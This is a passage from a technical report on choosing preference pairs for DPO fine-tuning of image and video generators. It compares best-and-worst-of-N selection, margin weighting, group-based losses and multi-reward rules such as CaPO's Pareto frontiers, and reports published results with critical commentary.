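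OmniScore combines seven measurements to score each clip. Two judge single frames, one for flaws such as blur and over-exposure and the other for beauty. Four compare frames to measure whether the subject keeps its appearance, whether the picture flickers, how smooth the motion is and how much motion there is. The last uses ViCLIP, a video model related to CLIP, to measure how well the clip matches the prompt. The first six have a weight of 4 each and the prompt match has a weight of 1, which is one twenty-fifth of the total.

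The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring clips for each prompt became the pair. Liu and colleagues then gave some pairs more influence on training than others. They sorted the scores of all the clips into narrow bins and counted the share of clips in each bin, $p(s)$. A pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

$$w = \left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{p(s^w)\,p(s^l)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $s^w$ and $s^l$ are the scores of the positive and the negative, and $b$ is a constant, roughly the share of clips in the fullest bin. Suppose that bin holds 8% of the clips, the positive's bin holds 2% and the negative's holds 0.5%. The square root is then 1%, and with $\alpha = 1$ the pair counts eight times as much as a pair whose clips both have the most common score. With $\alpha = 0$ all pairs count equally. The intention is to favour pairs with a clear difference, but the formula favours pairs with unusual scores. If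 all four clips for a prompt are dreadful, their pair gets a high weight even when its margin is tiny.

Training ran for 3,000 steps with eight pairs per step, or 2.4 passes over the 10,000 pairs. VBench is a video benchmark with separate scores for visual quality and semantics (how well the clips match their prompts). Its total score weights quality four times as heavily as semantics.

| Before → after | VBench total | Quality | Semantics | PickScore |
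|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 80.44 → 81.93 | 82.20 → 83.07 | 73.42 → 77.38 | 20.65 → 20.65 |
| T2V-Turbo | 80.95 → 81.80 | 82.71 → 83.80 | 73.93 → 73.81 | 21.15 → 21.18 |
| CogVideo | 79.30 → 79.80 | 82.35 → 83.00 | 67.10 → 66.99 | 19.81 → 19.79 |

All three generators improved on VBench, but OmniScore takes its component models from VBench, so the pairs were chosen and the results evaluated with largely the same models. PickScore, which was not used to choose the pairs, barely changed. The experiment is good evidence that training on best-and-worst pairs raises the score used to select them, but weak evidence that people would prefer the new clips. VBench's measure of motion also fell from 42.5 to 32.6 for VideoCrafter2, although it rose for the other two generators.

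In variations on the experiment, all with VideoCrafter2, DPO on the same pairs without the weights reached a total of 80.89, so the weights account for about two thirds of the 1.5-point gain. Fine-tuning on the positives alone gave a total of 78.78, lower than the untrained generator's, which suggests that the negatives are essential here. Choosing pairs by a single measurement also did worse than using OmniScore. Choosing them only for a stable subject lowered the total to 77.05 and even reduced the subject's stability, from 96.85 to 94.25.

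Liu and colleagues also compared four ways to form pairs from the four clips. Pairing only the best clip with the worst gave the highest total score, 81.93. Using every possible pair gave 81.32, pairing the best clip with each of the others gave 80.80, and pairing each of the others with the worst gave 80.73. Using every possible pair scored slightly higher on quality than using only the best and worst (83.46 against 83.07), so the latter's lead in total score comes entirely from semantics. These results modestly support best-and-worst-of-N selection, since they come from one generator and differ by only about a point.

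### What more candidates buy

Simple statistics can estimate the benefit of a larger N. The figures below are an illustration, not experimental results. They assume that, among candidates for one prompt, the score and the true quality (what people would judge) are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the two are linearly related with random scatter. They also assume a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between the two and random errors in the reward model.

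For two candidates picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher score is truly better is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

which is 67% when $\rho = 0.5$. When the two scores differ by $D$ standard deviations, the chance becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho D}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. A larger N makes the gap between best and worst wider, so more of the labels are correct.

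| N | Expected gap between best and worst, in standard deviations | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 67% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 79% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 86% |
| 16 | 3.53 | 92% |
| 32 | 4.14 | 95% |

A mediocre reward model can therefore produce a fairly clean dataset, because the developer uses it only to tell the extremes apart. A weaker model that gets 60% of random pairs right, roughly HPSv3's accuracy on MMRB2, would label about 79% of best-and-worst-of-16 pairs correctly, given that 60% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. The true figure could be lower, since benchmark pairs often come from different generators and may be easier to tell apart than candidates from a single generator.

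Each doubling of the number of candidates doubles the compute needed for generation but widens the gap by less than the previous doubling. Going from 4 candidates to 8 adds 0.79 standard deviations to the gap, while going from 16 to 32 adds 0.61. Developers have chosen very different numbers. Lu and colleagues drew two images per prompt, VideoDPO drew four clips, and CaPO, a method that combines several reward models, draws 16 images.

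The assumption of random error matters most. If the reward model gives higher scores to saturated colour, drawing more candidates makes a very saturated image more likely to be among them, so selection also widens the difference in colour between positives and negatives. The 92% would then greatly overstate how much a model can learn about quality from the pairs.

There is little direct evidence on N. VideoDPO's reported totals rise from 80.89 with two clips per prompt to 81.51 with three and 81.93 with four. However, the total, quality and semantic scores for two and three clips are identical to two decimal places to those for $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, respectively, in the test of the weights, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake. The paper also gives the main setting of $\alpha$ as 0.72 in the text but 1.0 beside the headline result.

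A developer could also use the same budget for more prompts, which still improved results at the scale Liu and colleagues tested. The total score fell from 81.93 to 80.83 when they used half of their prompts, and to 80.21 when they used a quarter.

### How wide the margin should be

The standard DPO loss treats all pairs alike, whatever the margin between their reward scores. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, tested whether this does harm. They generated four images per prompt and scored them with ImageReward. They then trained one generator on all six pairs, one on only the pair with the largest margin, and one on only the pair with the smallest. The generator trained on the largest margins improved fastest and ended highest, the one trained on the smallest margins improved slowly, and the one trained on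 all six pairs fell in between. They published these results only as curves, without numerical values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

They explain the result with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The first is plainly the best, and the other three are practically tied. Three of the six possible pairs match these tied images against each other, and DPO gives their arbitrary orderings the same weight as the clear wins.

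The pair with the largest margin always consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring images, so its positive also scores higher than the positive in most other pairs. Chen and colleagues did not separate the effect of the larger margin from the effect of the better positive. A study of language models did, and its results make the case for using the lowest-scoring candidate less clear.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, began with the usual method of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and found no steady improvement. One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, performed worse as the number grew.

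To find out why, the researchers generated 200 responses per prompt and kept seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and the ones closest to the mean score $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four language models on each. They then compared the resulting 84 models on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, using a win rate that corrects for answer length.

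Small margins again did badly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 34.63% when the positive came from $\mu + 2\sigma$ and the negative from $\mu + \sigma$. Moving the negative to $\mu - 2\sigma$ raised the win rate to 48.18%, about three points better than with the usual method. The best positives were the highest-scoring response or one near $\mu + 2\sigma$, and the best negative was the one near $\mu - 2\sigma$, not the lowest-scoring one. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets for which Xiao and colleagues tracked it, but the resulting models performed less well, so the researchers suspect overfitting.

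This warning about the minimum mostly doesn't apply to image and video datasets, because their N is much smaller. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 averages 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.77 for the lowest of 16 and 1.03 for the lowest of 4. The minimum averages $\mu - 2\sigma$ when N is about 27. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of 5 random responses as the negative and the best of the whole set as the positive. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, although for normally distributed scores it would average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. This suggests that the negative's exact position matters less than choosing one that is clearly bad but not the most extreme available.

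The warning could become relevant for images, which are cheap to generate. At the prices Karthik and colleagues report for Syn-Pic, generating and scoring 200 images for each of its 58,000 prompts would cost about $10,000. The worst of 200 might be a smeared image of a kind the generator almost never produces, and training it to avoid such images would teach it little. This is a guess, since the study behind the warning covers only text, but taking the negative from a small random subset is an easy precaution. The result about small margins has better support because it appeared in both images and text.

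VideoDPO performed worse when pairs with nearly equal scores were simply dropped. Dropping the quarter of pairs with the smallest margins lowered its VBench total from 81.93 to 81.42, dropping half lowered it to 81.29, and dropping three quarters lowered it to 80.08. Discarding a pair also removed its prompt, and Liu and colleagues think the loss of variety did the damage. Their test with fewer prompts supports this. Training on half the prompts without regard to margin gave 80.83, compared with 81.29 for the half with the widest margins. The near-ties were therefore less useful than other pairs, but they still helped.

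A developer who wants to drop them should therefore replace the lost prompts, or draw more candidates for the same prompts until a clear difference appears. The alternative is to keep every pair and reduce the influence of near-ties. Lu and colleagues do this by multiplying the DPO parameter $\beta$ by

$$f(\delta) = 2\sigma(\delta) - 1$$

where $\delta$ is the margin and $\sigma$ is again the function from the Bradley-Terry model. The factor is 0 for a tie and approaches 1 as the margin grows. A margin of 1.6 gives 0.66 and a margin of 0.1 gives 0.05, so at the start of training the second pair barely moves the generator. The scale of the scores matters here, because a reward model whose scores differ only in the second decimal would make every factor tiny.

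On FLUX.1-dev this factor raised the median PickScore from 23.06 to 23.16, about the same gain as from storing the noise. The score from HPSv2.1, the model that had labelled the pairs, rose from 31.08 to 31.66. These gains are small, but they came from pairs that most developers would consider poor, with only two images per prompt and no choice of which to keep.

### Which generator should make the candidates

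A developer can sample the candidates from the generator they will train, as VideoDPO did, or from several generators. For Syn-Pic, Karthik and colleagues gave each prompt to four image generators (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade) and kept one image from each.

They then ranked the four images by the votes of five reward models: HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward. Each model compares an image with each of the other three, which gives 15 comparisons per image, and the image's score $\phi$ is the fraction it wins. An image with 12 wins has a $\phi$ of 0.8. Counting votes avoids converting the five models' scores to a common scale, but it ignores how large each win was.

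To test the effect of using several generators, Karthik and colleagues built a second dataset in which SDXL made all four images from different noise. They trained SDXL on each dataset, then measured visual quality and how well the resulting models followed long prompts.

| | Prompt-following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL before training | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| Trained on its own images | 78.40 | 0.74 |
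| Trained on images from four generators | 79.26 | 0.81 |

SDXL's own images gave about four fifths of the gain in prompt-following but less than a quarter of the gain in visual quality. This is probably because a generator's candidates vary in how well they follow the prompt but have much the same visual quality. Improving visual quality would then require images from other sources. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium can't have been the main source of the improvement in visual quality, since its own images scored only 0.67.

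Mixing generators has a drawback, because some win more often than others. The labels then partly reflect which generator made each image, so the model being trained shifts towards the style of the most frequent winner, including traits unrelated to quality. A developer may want this if the winning generator is better. A model that is already strong has less to gain from such a mixture. Training on the full Syn-Pic dataset raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's prompt-following score by 1.2 points, from 85.54 to 86.78, compared with 4.6 points for SDXL.

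A generator also can't learn to do something it never does from its own candidates. Chen and colleagues show this with two skills, drawing the right number of objects and writing legible text. They measured how often one image was entirely correct and how often at least one of four was. The table gives both rates before training, and the single-image rate again after training on the generator's own images.

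| | One image correct | At least one of four correct | One image correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, counting | 41.8% | 66.5% | 61.1% |
| Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters), counting | 29.3% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 12.8% | 31.9% | 28.1% |
| Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters), text | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

After training, a single image was correct about as often as at least one of four had been before. Wan2.1 could hardly render text at all, and training on its own images helped little. A developer can measure the figure in the second column before building any dataset, and a very low value is a good reason to look for candidates elsewhere or to fine-tune on real examples first. An object detector and a text reader supplied the training scores and also judged the results, though on prompts held back from training.

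When the candidates come from the generator being trained, they go out of date as it improves. Chen and colleagues compared a fixed dataset with one they refreshed from the generator during training, and the refreshed one led to faster learning and a better final result on counting. A developer working offline can get part of this benefit by training for a while, then sampling again and building a new dataset.

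### Keeping the whole ranked group

Best-and-worst-of-N selection discards N − 2 candidates that the developer has already generated and scored. Three methods for images use all N candidates, and they differ in which information they take from the scores.

RankDPO, which Karthik and colleagues designed for Syn-Pic, computes a DPO loss for every pair in the group and weights the pairs by

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\phi_i} - 2^{\phi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

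where $\phi$ is an image's share of wins and $\tau$ is its rank, with 1 for the best. The first factor grows with the difference in wins, and the second gives more weight to differences near the top of the ranking. Suppose four images have shares of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The pair of best and worst then gets about four times the weight of the top two images, and 28 times the weight of the bottom two. It accounts for 45% of the total weight, and pairs that include the best image account for 85%. RankDPO is therefore a softer version of best-and-worst selection. It raised SDXL's prompt-following to 79.26, compared with 78.84 for ordinary DPO on the same data, and left visual quality unchanged at 0.81.

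Group Preference Optimization, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, does without pairs. If the logarithm and $\sigma$ are removed from the DPO loss, the sum over all pairs in a group becomes a weighted sum over single images. For four images the weights, from best to worst, are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Chen and colleagues then replace these fixed weights with standardised scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

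GRPO uses the same calculation. For the images that scored 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, the weights are 1.73, −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64. Under the fixed weights, the second image would have counted as a good example even though it scored barely higher than the last. In the margin test described above, this method did better than training on the largest-margin pairs alone.

Chen and colleagues call the simplified loss, which omits $\sigma$, equivalent to the ordinary one, but the two train the generator differently. In the ordinary loss, $\sigma$ reduces the gradient from pairs that the generator already separates well, and the simplified loss lacks this reduction. The reference model's error also becomes a constant that doesn't affect training, so nothing in the simplified loss keeps the generator close to its starting point. The researchers rely on a very small learning rate to do that.

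Standardising scores within each group also hides near-ties. If all the images for a prompt score within 0.02 of each other, dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives them weights as large as those in a group with large score differences. The method skips a group only if all its scores are identical.

The newest of the three is Diffusion LAIR, from Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*. It turns the scores for a prompt into positive shares that add up to one, then subtracts the average share:

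$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/T)} - \frac{1}{N}$$

With the temperature $T$ at 1, the bicycle images from the first example, which scored 1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.9, get weights of 0.18, −0.08, −0.16 and 0.07. A lower temperature gives the top image nearly all the positive weight. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_i w_i u_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i u_i^2$$

where $u_i$ is the reference model's denoising error on image $i$ minus the generator's, so a positive $u_i$ means that the generator has become better at that image. The second term penalises large changes in either direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value for each image, $u_i = N w_i / 2\lambda$. Every image thus has a definite target, and for a good image the target is above zero. Unlike in ordinary DPO, becoming worse at a good image always raises that image's part of the loss.

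Wang and colleagues also tested which information in the scores is useful. They grouped the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 by prompt, scored them with PickScore, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on versions of the data that kept different amounts of the score information.

| Information kept | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| Order of the images only | 21.73 | 0.58 |
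| Best image only | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| All scores | 21.99 | 0.81 |

Knowing only which image was best gave more than 90% of the gain from knowing all the scores. Ranking all the images without using the score gaps did worse than identifying only the best one, presumably because evenly spaced ranks exaggerate trivial differences, as the fixed weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3 do. Wang and colleagues could find no official code for RankDPO, so they wrote their own version of its loss, which reached only 0.40 on ImageReward.

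The scores in this comparison came from reward models, including one that had also supplied the training scores. GenEval is a more independent test, which checks whether the objects, colours and positions in a prompt appear in the image. The full method raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score from 42.4 to 51.4, while an existing version trained with DPO on Pick-a-Pic's human labels scored 43.3. These two trained versions differ in both labels and loss, so comparing them doesn't show how much keeping the group helped.

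These results give developers good reason to keep all the candidates and their scores, since doing so only takes extra storage. The case for training on the whole group is less clear, because the gains over a well-chosen pair are real but mostly small, and using a plain ranking may even do harm.

### What training on the best and worst aims at

The usual derivation of DPO assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the lower-scoring image is sometimes labelled as better, but best-and-worst selection always prefers the higher-scoring one. The loss then keeps falling as the positive becomes more likely relative to the negative, and only the limits of training stop that ratio from growing to infinity. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proposes a finite target, training a language model to produce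 in one attempt what it would have produced by drawing n responses and returning the best.

That target has a simple form:

$$p^{(n)}(x\mid c) = n\,Q(x)^{\,n-1}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the share of the reference model's outputs for the prompt that score lower than $x$. With n = 4, an output that scores higher than 90% of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely as before, and the median output becomes half as likely. No output can become more than four times as likely, however high its score. The exponential in DPO's usual target has no such limit, so a few outputs with extremely high scores can dominate the target.

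Gui and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs from the reference model outscores another single output from that model $n/(n+1)$ of the time. Choosing outputs this way gives a KL divergence from the reference model of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. They also show that no method with the same divergence could raise the win rate by more than one percentage point.

The "true quality" column below is this report's addition. It extends the earlier illustration and assumes normal distributions, random errors and a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality.

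| n | Win rate by the score | Win rate by true quality (illustration) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 89% | 70% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94% | 74% | 1.84 |
| 32 | 97% | 78% | 2.50 |

The near-optimality proof therefore applies to the reward model's score, not to human preferences. Even if the score's errors are purely random, the true win rate is far lower. A larger n also moves the generator further from where it started.

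To train towards this target, Gui and colleagues use the best and worst of n as a pair. They calculate how much more the log-likelihoods of the two should differ under the target than under the reference model. On average the answer is

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

which is 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18 for n = 8. Their loss is the squared distance from this value, so training has a point at which to stop, and the developer doesn't have to search for a good $\beta$.

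Like the DPO loss, this loss can fall while both responses become less likely. When that happened, the language models tended to shift towards very long responses. Gui and colleagues therefore added a second term that rewards a high likelihood for the best response. They tested the combined method, BoNBoN, on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and n of up to 8. At similar win rates, DPO and a related method nearly doubled the average response length, while BoNBoN changed it little. Training on the best responses alone barely improved on the reference model. VideoDPO similarly found that training only on positives gave poor results.

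The experiments cover only language models, whose likelihoods are easy to compute. For an image or video generator, a developer would have to use denoising errors instead, and the target values of 5.5 and 18 would no longer apply directly. The second term is easier to carry over because it becomes ordinary denoising training on the positive.

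## Combining several scores into one choice of pairs

Most developers want a generator to improve in several ways at once, and a single score rarely covers all of them. When each candidate has two or more scores, it is no longer obvious which candidate is best and which is worst, so the developer needs a rule for choosing the pair.

### Five candidates and three rules

In this invented example, a generator makes five images from the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", and three reward models each rate them from 0 to 10. Image A has glowing colours but a green door. Image D is drab and badly lit, but it is the only one with a properly blue door.

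| Image | Overall preference | Prompt match | Aesthetics | Sum | Comparisons won, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 6 | 19 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 3 |

Adding the scores with equal weights makes A the positive and D the negative. Training on this pair pushes the generator away from D, the only image that shows the door correctly. The choice of pair also depends on the weights, since tripling the weight on prompt match would select B and E instead.

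Voting, the method used for Syn-Pic, compares each image with the other four on each score and counts the wins. It selects B and E. A's very high aesthetic score no longer helps it much, because every win counts the same regardless of its margin.

A dominance rule accepts a pair only if the positive scores at least as high as the negative on every measure. Only three of the ten possible pairs pass: A over E, B over E and B over C. A developer who then takes the pair with the largest difference in total score gets A over E. D can't be in any pair, because it scores higher than every other image on prompt match and lower than every other image on the remaining measures.

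### Why raw scores cannot simply be added

Real scores, unlike the invented ones, don't share a scale. VQAScore is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, while VILA, an aesthetic predictor, rates images from 1 to 10. Suppose one image scores 0.9 on VQAScore and 6.0 on VILA, and another scores 0.5 and 6.5. The first matches the prompt far better and the second is only slightly prettier, but adding the scores puts the second ahead, 7.0 to 6.9.

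When scores are added together, those with a wider spread have more influence on the choice of pairs. Doubling the spread of the VILA ratings would double their influence, while adding ten to every rating would leave the choice unchanged. The usual remedy is to standardise each score before adding.

In *BalancedDPO*, Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared these options on image pairs from Pick-a-Pic. They relabelled the pairs with four scorers: HPS (a human-preference model), CLIP, PickScore and Aesthetic Score. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO, updating the reference model every 100 steps. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original model according to the same four scorers.

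| Label chosen by | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Sum of standardised scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| One scorer picked at random each time | 83.8% | 56.2% | 49.2% | 38.0% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Standardising helped on every measure, and voting helped more, but by a margin that is hard to believe. When the labels came from CLIP alone, the trained model's win rate on CLIP was only 57.9%. When they came from PickScore alone, its win rate on PickScore was 43.8%, worse than the untrained generator. Training on a score's own labels should at least raise that score, so the comparison runs may have been noisy or poorly tuned. The result is good evidence against adding raw scores, but weaker evidence that voting is better than adding standardised ones.

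A vote also discards information, because a three-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous decision. If four voters split evenly, the published formula gives the pair a label of zero, and the pair has no effect on training.

### CaPO

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces CaPO, a method that keeps more of this information. Lee, Li and colleagues, a different group from the one behind FestDPO, took 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB and generated 16 images per prompt with each model they were going to train, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This gave them 1.6 million images per model. They also tried 8 and 32 images per prompt, but considered 16 the best trade-off between computation and results. They used MPS, a preference model built on CLIP, to score overall preference, VQAScore to score prompt match, and VILA to score aesthetics.

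CaPO converts each score into a calibrated reward, which is the candidate's average predicted win rate against the other candidates for the same prompt:

$$R_{\mathrm{ca}}(x_i,c)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(c,x_i)-r(c,x_j)\big)$$

The four bicycle images from the start of the report scored 1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.9. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the first image a 71% chance of beating the second, 83% against the third and 57% against the fourth. Its calibrated reward is the average of these, 0.71. The same calculation gives the third image 0.24. With 16 candidates, each image's reward is the average over its 15 opponents.

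Calibrated rewards always lie between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of a single extreme score. If the reward model had given the first image 11.2 instead of 1.2, its raw gap over the third image would have risen from 1.6 to 11.6, but the calibrated gap only from 0.47 to 0.82.

However, the conversion does not give the three scores equal influence. VQAScore isn't a Bradley-Terry model, so Lee and colleagues estimated its win rates by dividing one image's score by the sum of the two. An image with 0.9 then beats one with 0.8 only 53% of the time. VILA wasn't fitted to the Bradley-Terry formula either, but they applied the formula to its ratings, and a lead of half a point gives a 62% win rate. SDXL's images average 0.83 on VQAScore, so most of its win rates for prompt match are probably close to 50%, and averaging the three rewards gives aesthetics more influence than prompt match.

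Choosing pairs from the frontiers avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the candidates on each score. The upper Pareto frontier contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, which in the table of five are A, B and D. The lower frontier contains those that dominate no other, which are C, D and E. Training draws a positive at random from the upper set and a negative from the lower one. D is in both sets. The method removes duplicates, but it's unclear from the published description whether D would still be used as a negative.

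A pair drawn this way can still contain a conflict. For example, A can be paired with C even though C matches the prompt better. Frontier selection is therefore looser than the dominance rule and keeps more of the data.

The last part of CaPO is its loss, which, unlike DPO's, trains the generator to reproduce the size of the gap:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta R-\beta\,(s(x^l,c,t)-s(x^w,c,t))\big)^2\Big]$$

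$\Delta R$ is the difference between the two images' calibrated rewards, averaged over the three reward models, and $s$ is again the generator's denoising error minus the reference model's. In the earlier worked example of the DPO loss, $s$ was −0.02 for the positive and 0.03 for the negative, and $\beta$ was 20, so the second term equals 1. DPO would keep pushing the two images apart, but with a calibrated gap of 0.47, CaPO's loss would pull the generator back because 1 is already larger than that gap. For two nearly equal images, the target is close to zero, so the generator learns little preference between them. If the supposed positive has the lower average reward, the target is negative and the loss trains the generator to prefer the other image.

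### What CaPO's experiments found

The table gives win rates against the original SDXL, as judged by the three reward models that also supplied the training scores. For "Merged", Lee and colleagues trained three generators, one per reward model, and blended their parameters into a single generator.

| How SDXL was trained | Overall preference (MPS) | Prompt match (VQAScore) | Aesthetics (VILA) |
|---|---|---|---|
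| DPO, aesthetics only | 52.6% | 46.4% | 81.8% |
| CaPO loss, aesthetics only | 54.1% | 49.6% | 83.1% |
| DPO, summed scores | 57.2% | 52.1% | 71.9% |
| DPO, merged | 56.5% | 52.2% | 74.3% |
| DPO, frontier pairs | 58.1% | 52.9% | 78.6% |
| CaPO loss, summed scores | 61.2% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| CaPO loss, merged | 59.4% | 52.8% | 77.6% |
| CaPO loss, frontier pairs | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |

The first row shows the risk of using a single score. DPO on the aesthetic score alone raised the aesthetic win rate to 81.8%, but the generator followed prompts less well than before, with a win rate of 46.4%. VILA doesn't take the prompt as input, so the labels didn't penalize images for matching it poorly. With all three scores and frontier pairs, DPO kept most of the aesthetic gain and slightly improved prompt match.

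Prompt match was hard to improve by any method. Even with pairs chosen by VQAScore alone, DPO reached a win rate of only 50.6% on VQAScore, while the aesthetic win rate rose to 55.9%. Perhaps SDXL's better-matching images were also prettier on average, and the difference in looks was easier to learn.

Frontier pairs did at least as well as summed scores throughout the table. The summed baseline also used calibrated rewards, so this is a fair test of the selection rule. But most of the advantage is in aesthetics, where the generator was already gaining most. This pattern was stronger on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. With the CaPO loss, frontier pairs had an aesthetic win rate of 69.3%, compared with 57.0% for summed scores, but their prompt match win rate was only 55.7%, compared with 54.3%. Merging came close to frontier selection on this model and was slightly ahead on overall preference, at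 59.4% against 59.0%. Merging needs three training runs, but the developer can change the blend afterwards without retraining.

Lee and colleagues also gave more weight to the noisier stages of denoising, a less prominent choice that mattered more than the selection rule. When they removed this weighting from the full method on SDXL, the win rates fell from 61.2%, 54.6% and 79.2% to 56.5%, 51.8% and 70.8%. They used the same weighting for DPO, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but a developer who copied only the frontiers might see smaller gains.

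The researchers used reward models for nearly all the grading and to choose which version of each generator to test. They generated images every 1,000 steps and kept the version with the highest win rate. They made those images from some of the same prompts used in the SDXL tests. On GenEval, a more independent check, the full method raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.59 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's from 0.68 to 0.71. SDXL's counting score rose from 0.39 to 0.48, while its score for placing objects stayed at 0.15.

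Five human raters also judged images for each of 200 prompts. Raters preferred the CaPO version to the original 54.5% of the time for SDXL and 53.5% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A thousand votes have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and more if raters of the same pair tend to agree, so the improvement in SDXL is probably real but small. The reward model's figure of 79.2% for aesthetics greatly exaggerates the improvement people noticed.

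### Labels from scores and labels from people

Lee and colleagues also compared training on score-labelled pairs with training on human-labelled ones. For the human-labelled pairs, they used the published SDXL model that Wallace and colleagues had trained with DPO on Pick-a-Pic. For the score-labelled pairs, they generated 16 images with SDXL for each of the 58,000 Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts and paired the images with the highest and lowest PickScores. They trained one generator on these pairs with DPO and another with the CaPO loss.

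| Training | PickScore | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, human labels | 22.71 | 11.59 | 0.834 | 6.049 |
| DPO, PickScore labels | 22.74 | 11.59 | 0.825 | 6.074 |
| CaPO loss, PickScore labels | 22.83 | 11.71 | 0.838 | 6.141 |

With DPO, the synthetic pairs gave a slightly higher PickScore than the human-labelled pairs but a lower prompt match. The original SDXL scored 0.826 on VQAScore in the group's other tests, so only the human-labelled pairs improved prompt match. This fits PickScore's tendency to score prettier images higher. However, the two sets of pairs also contain different images, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

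Training with the CaPO loss on the same synthetic pairs beat the human-labelled version on all four scores, so part of the problem with those pairs was how DPO used them. People preferred the CaPO-trained SDXL to the human-labelled version 52.0% of the time, which is too close to even to show a difference. On this evidence, the synthetic pairs were about as good as the human-labelled ones, and they cost little to make.

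### VisionReward's dominance rule for video

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a reward model that answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a video, such as whether the details are refined or whether the camera is stable. The model is a vision-language model, and its questions are grouped into nine dimensions. A video's score on a dimension is the weighted sum of its "yes" answers, with weights learned from human choices. The researchers applied strict dominance, so two videos could form a pair only if one scored at least as high as the other on all nine dimensions.

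They collected about 22,000 prompts, generated four videos for each with the open generator CogVideoX-2B, and ended up with about 9,400 pairs. They then trained one copy of the generator on these pairs with DPO and another on pairs chosen by VideoScore.

| | Original | VideoScore pairs | VisionReward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.272 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| Amount of motion | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.036 |
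| Physics | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.337 |
| Preservation of objects | 0.584 | 0.557 | 0.661 |
| VBench, multiple objects | 68.43 | 68.66 | 71.54 |
| VBench, scene | 55.60 | 56.25 | 57.57 |
| VBench, human action | 98.20 | 97.60 | 98.40 |
| VBench, appearance style | 24.20 | 23.96 | 24.02 |

Training on the pairs chosen by VideoScore made the generator worse on six of the eight measures and slightly better on two. The first four rows come from the researchers' own benchmark, which uses VisionReward's dimensions and so favours the pairs VisionReward chose. On VBench, which is more neutral, the VideoScore pairs made little difference in either direction. Human annotators also preferred the generator trained on VisionReward's pairs. But this experiment changed both the reward model and the selection rule, so VideoScore's poor accuracy on newer clips could explain the result even if the dominance rule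 had no effect.

In a second experiment, on the larger CogVideoX-5B, Xu and colleagues varied only the rule for choosing pairs. They scored the videos with VisionReward and chose about 5,000 pairs either by total score or by dominance with a minimum gap in total score.

| | Original | Total score | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
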